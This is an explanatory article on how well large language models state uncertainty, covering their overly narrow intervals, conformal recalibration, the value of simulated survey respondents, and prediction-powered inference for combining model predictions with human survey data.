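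Distributions that are too wide or too narrow overall could still be useful if the wider ones had larger errors. This was true for NHANES, but not reliably for the other two datasets. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort, the system prompt or the method of asking made little difference.

These distributions are estimated to be worth about five real observations overall, but their value varies widely between subjects. Renda and colleagues compared o4-mini, one of the better models, with estimates from small random samples of the real data. The middle column below shows how often the model's estimate alone was closer to the truth than the sample's. The last column shows how often combining the sample with the model's distribution gave a better estimate than combining it with a flat prior.

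| Dataset and sample size | Model alone closer than sample | Sample better with model's prior |
|---|---|---|
| Glassdoor, 5 | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Glassdoor, 30 | 8.7% | 70.5% |
| PitchBook, 5 | 50.8% | 69.6% |
| PitchBook, 30 | 50.8% | 81.6% |
| NHANES, 5 | 74.3% | 70.4% |
| NHANES, 30 | 37.8% | 50.4% |

The model did worse than an estimate from five observations on Glassdoor, but about as well as an estimate from 30 on PitchBook, probably because a few companies raise enormous sums, which makes the average of 30 companies very noisy. The win rates also ignore the size of the errors. Most models had average errors no smaller than those from five observations, even where they were closer to the true value more often, which suggests that they were occasionally very wrong.

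The last column is the best evidence that stated distributions have practical value, though the baseline was weak. The flat prior for a quantity such as a salary was centred on zero with a variance of 100,000, so it contained almost no information. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) used a stronger baseline. It elicited priors on regression coefficients, such as how house prices change with income, from Claude Opus 4.7 and a small Gemini model, and compared the results with the best standard prior for each dataset. The models' priors clearly helped on one of four datasets, where they reduced prediction error by 5.8%, helped marginally on two, and hurt on the fourth. On 18 further problems, they helped with six and hurt with four.

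The stated uncertainty was the least reliable part of these priors. The intervals it implied contained between 10% and 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the case. Zou and Liu therefore kept the model's central estimate and let the data determine its weight. This cut the harm from a wrong estimate, measured against a standard weak prior, to a quarter.

An example shows why the weight matters so much. Suppose a model estimates that 18% of a population has a condition, with an interval of 15% to 21%, and the true share is 40%. Taken literally, that interval gives the model's estimate the weight of a survey of about 630 people. If a real survey of 100 people finds 40 cases, the combined estimate is

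(630 × 0.18 + 40) / (630 + 100) = 0.21

With a weight of five people instead, the combined estimate is 39%.

Zou and Liu got a more encouraging result when they replaced the variable names with labels such as "feature_1". Opus 4.7 then gave every coefficient a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a standard way to express ignorance. GPT-4o had kept its standard deviation of 0.1 even for variables with random names. So at least one newer model can give a wide distribution when it obviously has no relevant information. Questions on which it has some information, but not much, are a harder case.

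### Missing tails

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for the narrow intervals. Its benchmark, FermiEval, consists of rough estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model answers with a range of powers of ten. The 99% intervals of three small models contained the correct answer 65% of the time on average.

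Asking GPT-4o mini for a higher confidence level hardly improved its coverage, which was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. A 99% interval should be much wider than a 90% one, so the requested level had little effect on the intervals the model gave.

Epstein and colleagues call their explanation the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has inferred a sensible distribution for the answer, but on each occasion works with only a slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice contains a fraction β of the probability, an interval that is meant to have coverage c will really have coverage of

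c × β

With β at 0.65, this gives 58% for 90% intervals, 62% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals, close to GPT-4o mini's results.

Suppose the full distribution for a population share is a bell curve with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 10% to 30%, and its 99% interval from about 7% to 33%. A model that works only with the middle 65% of the distribution would give a 95% interval of 15.6% to 24.4% and a 99% interval of 15.4% to 24.6%. The model's 99% interval is barely wider than its 95% interval because the model leaves out the tails.

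The theory fits the flat coverage, but so does a simpler account in which the model writes a range of about its usual width whatever confidence level the user requests. A better test is whether repeated answers vary as the theory requires. In the theory, the slice moves at random from one answer to the next, and Epstein and colleagues prove that asking many times and taking extreme values of the stated bounds would then recover the full distribution. That distribution could still be centred in the wrong place, and Zou and Liu's results suggest that it often is, at least for regression coefficients. They found that the errors in repeated answers had correlations above 0.9, and that the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single one.

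Models can do much better when the question is about variation between people. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) gave models a person's sex and an age the person had reached, and asked them to guess the age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these probabilities with official US life tables. Five reasoning models gave an average probability of 53.5%, when the correct average was 54.2%. Six chat models without reasoning gave 66.5%, when the correct average was 52.8%. As a group, the models were overconfident on the hardest questions, which were about guesses being within one year of the truth. Their average probability there was 34.2%, when the correct average was 9.6%.

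A model can learn the spread of lifespans from published life tables, but no comparable table lists how wrong the model's own estimates of population shares tend to be.

### Other questions and newer models

The 9 to 44% range doesn't hold for every kind of question. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numbers that appeared in the news after the models' training ended, such as the annual shortfall in silver supply. When the models could search older news articles, coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models fell short of 90%, but by much less than in the population test.

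More reasoning usually helped here. Coverage for Claude Opus 4.5, which Hobor and colleagues also tested, rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. Background information and search generally helped too. These prompts gave the models relevant facts to reason about, whereas reasoning cannot recover a survey result that a model never learned. GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without stating a confidence level. As in FermiEval, the shortfall in coverage grew at higher confidence levels.

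Newer models within a family generally had better coverage, so the models of late 2026 may well have better coverage on populations than those of 2025. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for models released since mid-2026. The closest is a benchmark, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), which gave twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented datasets and tools for analysing them, and asked for quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. The models' 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate on yes/no questions in both of the benchmark's exams, but came fourth in the harder exam because of its intervals.

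About three quarters of the misses were centred on the truth but too narrow. That error is easier to correct than estimating 18% for a condition that 40% of people have. The models were also given the data, so the benchmark measures statistical analysis more than knowledge of populations. Still, the results suggest that overly narrow intervals remain a problem even for models that are very good at the rest of the analysis.

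### Conformal recalibration

Users can resize the intervals themselves without waiting for better models. Conformal recalibration uses a model's errors on questions with known answers to work out how wide its intervals should have been. The version Hobor and colleagues used has four steps.

1. Collect calibration questions that have known answers and resemble the questions of interest. Ask the model for an estimate and an interval on each, with the same prompt and settings as for the new questions.
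2. Give each answer a score, which is the error divided by the width of the stated interval. In symbols, s = |y − ŷ| / (u − l), where y is the truth, ŷ the estimate, and l and u the stated bounds.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position k = (n + 1) × 0.95, rounded up. This score is the multiplier, q.
4. For each new question, replace the stated interval with ŷ ± q × (u − l).

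For example, if a model answers 12% with an interval of 10% to 14% and the truth is 20%, the error is 8 points, the width is 4 points and the score is 2. Now suppose that the multiplier turns out to be 3. The model's answer to a new question is 18%, with an interval of 15% to 21%. The width is 6 points, so the new interval is

18 ± 3 × 6 = 0 to 36

The original interval reached 3 points either side of the estimate and the new one reaches 18, so it is six times as wide. The formula multiplies the width by 2q because the new interval extends q full widths on each side of the estimate. Hobor and colleagues report that their multipliers (q) were typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that the intervals had to become 2 to 5 times as wide, but under their formula these multipliers make the intervals 4 to 10 times as wide.

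An interval of 0% to 36% is about as wide as one from a random survey of 17 people. It better reflects how informative the model's answer is than the original interval, which was about as wide as one from a survey of 630.

Epstein and colleagues used a version that extends every interval by the same amount at both ends instead of multiplying its width. This brought coverage close to the requested level for all their models and more than halved the average penalty for 99% intervals, under a scoring rule that counts both width and the distance of any miss. Multiplying makes more sense if the model's errors tend to be larger when its intervals are wider. If all its intervals have about the same width, the choice hardly matters.

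### How many calibration questions a guarantee needs

The guarantee does not depend on how the model works. Suppose a user has 19 calibration questions and one new question, all drawn at random from the same pool. Each of the 20 is equally likely to have the largest score, so the new question has a 1 in 20 chance of having it. If the user sets the multiplier to the largest of the 19 known scores, the interval for the new question has a 95% chance of containing the truth.

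Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions, which is too few for 95% intervals. With 15 questions, the third step uses the score at position 16 × 0.95 = 15.2, rounded up to 16, but there are only 15 scores. Using the largest score guarantees only 15/16 coverage, or 93.75%. At least 19 questions are needed for 95% intervals, 9 for 90% intervals, and 99 for 99% intervals.

Software can calculate forecast intervals incorrectly without the user noticing. In one test on real data series, *pyconformal* (2026) found that 90% intervals based on ten past errors covered about 80% of outcomes. The method used a value just above the second-largest error, but the correct rule required the largest.

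The difference between 93.75% and 95% is small. A bigger worry is that coverage depends on which calibration questions happen to be drawn. With 19 of them, the chance that long-run coverage falls below 90% is about one in seven. For any number from 19 to 38, the multiplier is the largest score, so the worst answer sets the width of every new interval. Hobor and colleagues had at most 30 calibration questions for each combination of model, effort and dataset, so this applied to all their results. With 100 questions, the multiplier would be the fifth-largest score, and one strange answer would no longer determine it.

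Recalibration also doesn't change the estimates themselves. If a model's health figures are usually about half the true ones, intervals widened enough to include the true values will extend just as far in the wrong direction. It would be more efficient to correct the estimates first, using a separate set of known answers, and then recalibrate the intervals around them.

### What the guarantee covers

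The 95% is an average over questions like those in the calibration set. Suppose that nine tenths of the questions are about rare conditions and one tenth about common ones. Intervals that always contain the truth for rare conditions and do so only half the time for common ones have coverage of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

The guarantee holds, but someone who asks only about common conditions gets intervals that contain the true value half the time. Calibrating separately for each kind of question solves this but requires at least 19 questions of each kind.

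The new questions must also resemble the old ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested this requirement in simulations that did not involve language models. With 500 calibration cases, 95% intervals had the right coverage on similar cases. As the new cases became less similar, coverage fell to 89.5%, 81.3% and then 70.9%. Giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resembled the new ones restored the coverage, but at the largest shift it reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 73.

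Memorisation causes a similar problem if the model saw the answers to the calibration questions in training but not the answers to the user's new ones. If a model has memorised the answers to 80% of a large calibration set, those questions all have scores near zero, so the multiplier only has to be large enough for three quarters of the rest to reach 95% overall. On new questions, where the model can't rely on memory, the "95%" intervals will cover only 75% of the true answers. Calibration questions should therefore have answers the model is unlikely to have seen, such as questions about a survey published after its training ended or about unusual combinations of characteristics like those in OpenEstimate.

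Even with perfect calibration questions, the procedure doesn't turn an interval into a posterior. With wide enough intervals, it would achieve 95% coverage even for a program that answered every question with a random number, so good coverage after recalibration is no evidence that the model had sensible beliefs beforehand. The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a particular interval is right, given everything the user knows. If a reliable survey has just found that 40% of a similar population has the condition, the user shouldn't give the interval of 0% to 36% a 95% probability, even though the procedure may still be right 95% of the time.

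The procedure also gives no reason to consider 18% more probable than 30%, so the user must add an assumption about how probability is distributed within the interval before applying Bayes' rule. The user could assume a bell curve fitted to the range from 0% to 36% and use it as the prior. This prior is much safer than the one the model stated. In the earlier example, the real survey of 100 people with 40 cases would move the estimate to about 37% instead of 21%.

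## Intervals computed from simulated respondents

A researcher who distrusts the intervals that models state can compute one instead. The usual way is to generate many simulated answers to a survey question, take the share of yeses, and apply the formula that pollsters use for a random sample. If k simulated respondents answer and a share p of them says yes, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / k)

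The interval formula works for people because each randomly chosen person is a new observation of the population. A simulated respondent is only a new observation of the model, so the formula gives an interval for the share of yes answers the model would produce if sampled indefinitely. That share may differ from the population's.

### A model that is five points off

Suppose half of a population would say yes to a question, and a model says yes 55% of the time. The table shows what happens as the researcher generates more answers.

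| Simulated answers | Typical 95% interval | Chance that it contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% ± 9.8 points | 83% |
| 1,000 | 55% ± 3.1 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 55% ± 1.0 point | 0% |

At about 380 answers, the margin equals the model's error and coverage is roughly 50%. With a sample of real people, coverage would be about 95% at every size in the table.

The estimate's typical error falls from 7.1 points with 100 answers to 5.2 with 1,000 and 5.0 with 10,000, so generating more answers helps somebody who only wants a best guess. But the extra answers remove only the random part of the error, which is the only part the formula measures. An error of five points is fairly small for a model, compared with the mean of 8.6 that Ahn and colleagues found.

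### Why separate answers can't show uncertainty about the population

The method would fail even if the model were a perfect Bayesian, so the model's bias can't be the whole explanation. Suppose an analyst has the Beta(8,4) posterior and predicts one respondent in each of many separate conversations. The analyst will predict yes about two thirds of the time. As the predictions accumulate, the pollsters' interval shrinks toward 2/3, while the posterior's 95% interval still runs from 0.39 to 0.89.

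To see why, think of each prediction as having two steps: pick a value of θ from the posterior, then say yes with probability θ. Every separate conversation starts with a new θ, so the high values and the low ones cancel out in the average. The variance of the average of k such answers is 0.222/k, which goes to zero. If all k answers shared one value of θ, as real respondents from one population do, the variance would be

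0.017 + 0.205/k

The 0.017 is the epistemic part, and it does not shrink as k grows. Its square root, 0.13, is the standard deviation of the Beta(8,4) posterior.

A researcher can't recover the missing part with a better formula. An analyst who knows from a full census that θ is exactly 2/3 would produce answers statistically identical to those of the unsure analyst, so a researcher can't distinguish the two from the answers alone.

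Giving each simulated respondent a different persona doesn't help either. Personas add variation between respondents, but the average still settles on the model's rate of yeses averaged over the personas. Generating all the respondents in a single conversation could reveal a predictor's posterior, but only if the predictor doesn't have the drift and order effects that language models showed in the earlier tests.

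An interval based on the disagreement between several models would also be too narrow, because different models mostly make the same mistakes. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models estimate the results of 961 survey questions. The estimates of the two best models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, were closer to each other (average squared distance 0.011) than to the true results (0.028 and 0.031). When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

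### Too little variety

The usual formula also depends on how much the answers vary. The share of yeses determines the variation for a yes/no question, but for ratings on a scale, a model can get the average right and the variation wrong. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the model's have one of 10, the interval will be half as wide as it should be, even before accounting for any bias.

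Aher and colleagues (2023) simulated groups of people guessing general-knowledge figures, and found that larger models often gave unnaturally accurate answers. If every simulated person gives the right answer, the interval has zero width. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT a series of personas and had it rate social and political groups on a scale from cold to warm. The average ratings were close to those in a US election survey, but the individual ratings varied less than people's. The same prompt also gave significantly different results over a three-month period, which an interval from a single run can't reflect.

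The most detailed evidence comes from operations management, the study of how firms run things like inventories and auctions. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) gave eleven models the instructions from nine laboratory experiments that several teams had recently repeated with people. The best models reproduced the published effects in seven of the nine, by a strict standard of statistical significance, but the distributions of their answers differed from the human ones. The paper measured this mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one would have to move the simulated answers along the scale to turn them into the human ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in spread accounted for more than 70% of that distance in four experiments. In one of these, where participants decided how many units of a product to order, people's orders covered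 a wide range, while the models mostly chose from a handful of values.

Asking Llama to explain its reasoning first often moved its average closer to the human one but did little to bring the spread closer. Its written reasoning suggests this is because some simulated managers responded to uncertainty by repeating the same decision every round, whereas real participants tended to react to their latest result. In many experiments, the simulated managers who repeated their decisions had distributions further from the human ones.

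Adjusting the temperature and other sampling settings worked more consistently. This makes simulated people look more varied, which matters when simulating a market. But it does little to fix an interval, because doubling the standard deviation only doubles the margin of error, which still shrinks towards zero as more answers are collected.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent papers still treat low variety as a problem. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, attribute part of it to post-training, which narrows the range of a model's responses. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, point out that models can also exaggerate the differences between groups. A simulated sample could then have about the right overall spread by accident, because too little variety within groups offsets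 too much between them.

The spread of repeated answers can still be useful. Jiang and Liu used human data to train a correction that takes a whole set of repeated answers as input, instead of a single answer. It reduced the error in predicted population averages by up to 58% compared with the uncorrected model, but it doesn't produce intervals.

### Choosing how many answers to generate

If too many simulated answers make an interval too narrow, a researcher could generate fewer. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Survey Simulations*, use questions with known human results to choose how many answers to generate. For 95% intervals, their method works as follows.

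1. Collect past questions that resemble the new one and have human results. Generate a large number of simulated answers to each.
2. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, compute an interval for every past question from its first k simulated answers. Record how often the intervals miss the human average.
3. Find the largest k for which the miss rate is at most 2.5%, both at k and at every smaller number.
4. Generate that many answers to the new question and compute the interval in the same way.

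The limit is 2.5% instead of 5% because the human averages come from samples and differ slightly from the true population averages. When an interval misses the true average, there is about an even chance that the sample average is even farther from the interval, so the interval misses it too. The observed miss rate is therefore at least about half the real one.

The intervals in step 2 are also √C times as wide as usual, where the researcher chooses C > 1. Without this widening, the method might find no suitable k. An expanded version of the paper, *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, shows that for bell-curve data, the ordinary formula has coverage below 95% at every sample size if the model is at all inaccurate.

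In the example of the model that says 55% when the truth is 50%, the widened margin equals the five-point error when

k / C = 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 0.05² = 380

If the model made an error of this size on every question, the method would select about 380 × C simulated answers when C is large, and the margin would stay near five points. If the model's estimate were 65% instead, k / C would be 39 and the margin would be 15 points, so the margin now reflects how wrong the model tends to be.

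Huang and colleagues interpret k / C as the number of people whose survey answers would tell us as much about the population as the model does. They compare the model to a call centre with hidden staff drawn at random from the population, where each query goes to one staff member. A caller who rang endlessly would learn the staff's average opinion exactly, but would learn no more about the population than a survey of the whole staff would reveal.

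### What the guarantee and the number mean

With m past questions, the chance that the new interval contains the truth is at least about

0.95 − √(2/m)

As with conformal recalibration, the new question must come from the same source as the old ones, and the probability is an average over such questions. The second term is large, so with 231 past questions the formula guarantees only 86% coverage. Guaranteeing 94% would take 20,000 questions. Actual coverage can be much higher than this lower bound.

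The researchers tested eight models, the newest of them GPT-5 mini, on two sets of questions. One had 385 opinion questions from Pew Research surveys, with answers scored from −1 to 1. The other had 412 mathematics questions from an online learning platform, and the aim was to estimate the share of pupils who would answer correctly. In each of 100 random splits, they used three fifths of the questions to choose k and the rest to test the intervals. Miss rates were consistently close to or below the target. On opinions, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people, the most of any model. On mathematics, every model was equivalent to about 20 pupils or fewer.

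The figure of 58 is easy to misread because, for these tests, the researchers replaced the pollsters' formula with a more cautious one that is valid at any sample size but gives much wider intervals. If the simulated scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval for a model worth 58 people extends about 0.55 to either side of the average, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the pollsters' formula, 58 real people would give a margin of 0.13, and about three would give a margin of 0.55.

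The mathematics intervals are even less informative. For a model whose simulated answers are as informative as those of 20 real pupils, the cautious formula gives a margin of more than 50 percentage points. An interval that wide can hardly miss the true value unless nearly all the simulated pupils get a question right or nearly all get it wrong. The first case would fit the finding by Aher and colleagues that simulated people can be unnaturally accurate.

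The intervals are valid, but with these models they may be too wide to be useful. The method accepts any formula for the interval, so the number of human respondents that the simulated ones are worth has a clear meaning only when the formula is given too.

### How much weight a model's answer deserves

Bang and colleagues avoid this complication by defining worth through average error. They count a model as worth r respondents if its mean squared error over a set of questions equals that of a random sample of r people. By this measure, a model that is always off by five points on evenly split yes/no questions is worth 100 people, because a random sample of 100 is typically off by five points. The calculation above gave 380 because a sample needs 380 people for a 95% margin of five points.

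Their sixteen models were worth between 6 and 23 respondents on the older surveys, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked highest. On 250 questions from polls taken after the models' training, the range was 7 to 49, probably because most of those polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where the models do better. The researchers mostly asked the models directly for the percentage of people who would choose each option. Simulating a panel of sixteen personas did not consistently give better results, so a user who only wants a population share may not need simulated respondents.

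The worth is an average, and errors were very uneven. The best model's worst tenth of questions accounted for half of its total squared error. But the number does tell a researcher how to combine a model's estimate c with the share x from a survey of n people:

(n × x + r × c) / (n + r)

Suppose 40 of 100 people say yes, and a model that is as informative as 23 respondents estimates 50%. Weighting the two estimates by 100 and 23 gives a combined estimate of 42%. On average, such estimates are as accurate as a survey of 123 people. The researchers found almost exactly this gain when they used other surveys to set the model's weight.

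If the researcher adds 10,000 simulated answers to the 100 real ones and treats them all as answers from people, the estimate becomes 49.9%. The real answers barely affect this estimate, and its average accuracy drops to that of a survey of about 23 people.

Combining models added little here too. The sixteen models together would have been worth 207 respondents if their errors had been unrelated, but the best combination was worth 25. Real data from the same survey helped much more. On weekly US polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents alone, 39 when its prompt included the results of three other questions, and 51 when it included half the survey. For estimates about a subgroup, such as one party's voters, adding the result for the whole population raised the model's worth from 27 respondents to 163. These figures describe average accuracy and don't provide an interval with known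 coverage for any one question.

### Prediction-powered inference

To get such an interval, the researcher needs some human answers to the question itself. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses these answers to measure the model's error and subtract it. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) places the method in a long tradition in survey statistics of combining a random sample with a model's predictions.

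The researcher needs descriptions of a large number of people, N, for instance from census records, and the real answers of a smaller random sample of n people with the same kind of description. The model predicts an answer f for everyone in both groups. With y for a real answer, the estimate is

(average of f over the N people) + (average of y − f over the n people)

Suppose the model's predictions for 10,000 people average 55%. In a survey of 500 people, 49.5% say yes, while the model's predictions for those same people average 54%. The model is 4.5 points too high, so the estimate is 55 − 4.5 = 50.5%.

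The variance also has two parts:

Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

Suppose the predictions have a variance of 0.05 and the differences y − f have a variance of 0.20. The 95% margin is then 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 for the survey alone. A survey without the predictions would need 617 people to reach the same margin. The gain is modest, but the interval is valid for the population. The interval from the 10,000 simulated answers in the first example was not, because its one-point margin was centered on the wrong number.

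A constant bias does no harm here. If the model were 30 points too high for everybody, the correction would be larger and the margin the same. What matters is whether the predictions help to tell people apart. If they explain a share R² of the variation in real answers, and N is very large, the survey becomes as precise as one with

n / (1 − R²)

respondents. An R² of 0.10 adds 11% to the sample, and an R² of 0.40 adds 67%.

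Poor predictions can make the corrected estimate less precise than the survey alone. Suppose a model's simulated answers vary as much as real ones but have a correlation of only 0.3 with them. The differences y − f then have 1.4 times the variance of the real answers. Multiplying every prediction by a factor λ between 0 and 1 solves this. With λ = 0.3, the variance of the differences falls to 0.91 times that of the real answers. The researcher can estimate the best λ from the human sample, and it will be near zero if the model is useless.

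### Corrected surveys in practice

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) shows how much λ matters. It estimates Americans' average daily calorie intake and the average answers to two Pew questions, using four small models and 100 human answers for each correction. It compares four ways of producing the simulated answers, two with prompts and two with fine-tuning. The table gives the range of the four averages.

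| Estimate | Average error, as a share of the true value | Effective sample size, compared with 100 human answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated answers only | 35–86% | not applicable |
| Corrected, λ = 1 | 7–19% | 32–43% smaller |
| Corrected, best λ | 3–5% | 1–7% larger |

The correction removed most of the error, but this was mainly due to the human answers. Those answers alone would have given a more precise estimate than the full correction did. With the best λ, the largest gain on any one question was 14%, for calorie intake. The researchers also found that, under a fixed budget, it is better to use most of the human answers for the correction than for fine-tuning.

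Wei and Zhu tested the method on a much larger scale, with 37 opinion measures from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 health measures from the 2017 National Health Interview Survey. The large group came from Census Bureau files describing more than three million people. Besides language models, Wei and Zhu used conventional algorithms trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys. The table shows the average gain in effective sample size when estimating a population average.

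| Source of predictions | Opinion survey | Health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm trained on earlier rounds | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| Algorithm trained on the same round | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| Best language model | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so the gain from the best language model was equivalent to about 100 extra interviews, and the gain from the best algorithm to about 270. These small gains are consistent with Ahn and colleagues' finding that models explain little of the difference between individuals. Gains for regression coefficients, such as the difference between men and women after adjusting for age, were usually even smaller.

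Language models have an advantage when a question is new and nobody has data to train an algorithm. For people's ratings of their own health, GPT-5 mini's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers. An algorithm reached 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000.

The method depends on the human sample, so if the people who answer a survey differ from those who refuse, the correction carries that error into the estimate. The descriptions in both files must also mean the same thing and represent the same population. With very few respondents, or in small subgroups, the correction becomes unstable and the interval unreliable. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no universal minimum number of respondents, because the number needed depends on factors such as the response rate, the subgroup and how much the answers vary.

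### Human data and guarantees compared

| Method | Human data needed | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Pollsters' formula on simulated answers | None | An interval for the model's own average |
| Choosing the number of answers (Huang and colleagues) | Results for many similar questions, but none for the new one | Approximate coverage, averaged over similar questions |
| Weighted average (Bang and colleagues) | Past surveys to set the weight, and a sample for the new question | Lower average error, without a guarantee for the interval |
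| Prediction-powered inference | A random sample that answers the new question, and descriptions of many more people | Approximate 95% coverage for this question, if the sample is large enough |

A researcher who can't ask anybody the new question can use only the second option or conformal recalibration of the model's estimate, which needs the same kind of data. If even a few dozen randomly chosen people can be asked, their answers alone may well give a narrower interval than the simulation. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1, 30 people give a margin of about 0.18, a third of what the cautious formula gave for GPT-4o.

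The choice between a weighted average and prediction-powered inference depends partly on the size of the survey. A weighted average with a model worth 23 respondents adds the same amount of information whether the survey has 100 people or 10,000. Prediction-powered inference adds a percentage, so a gain of 2.8% is worth about three people in a survey of 100 and 280 in a survey of 10,000. The two gains are equal at about 820 respondents. Below that, weighting is more accurate on average, but a researcher who needs a valid interval for one particular question still has to use prediction-powered inference or the survey alone.
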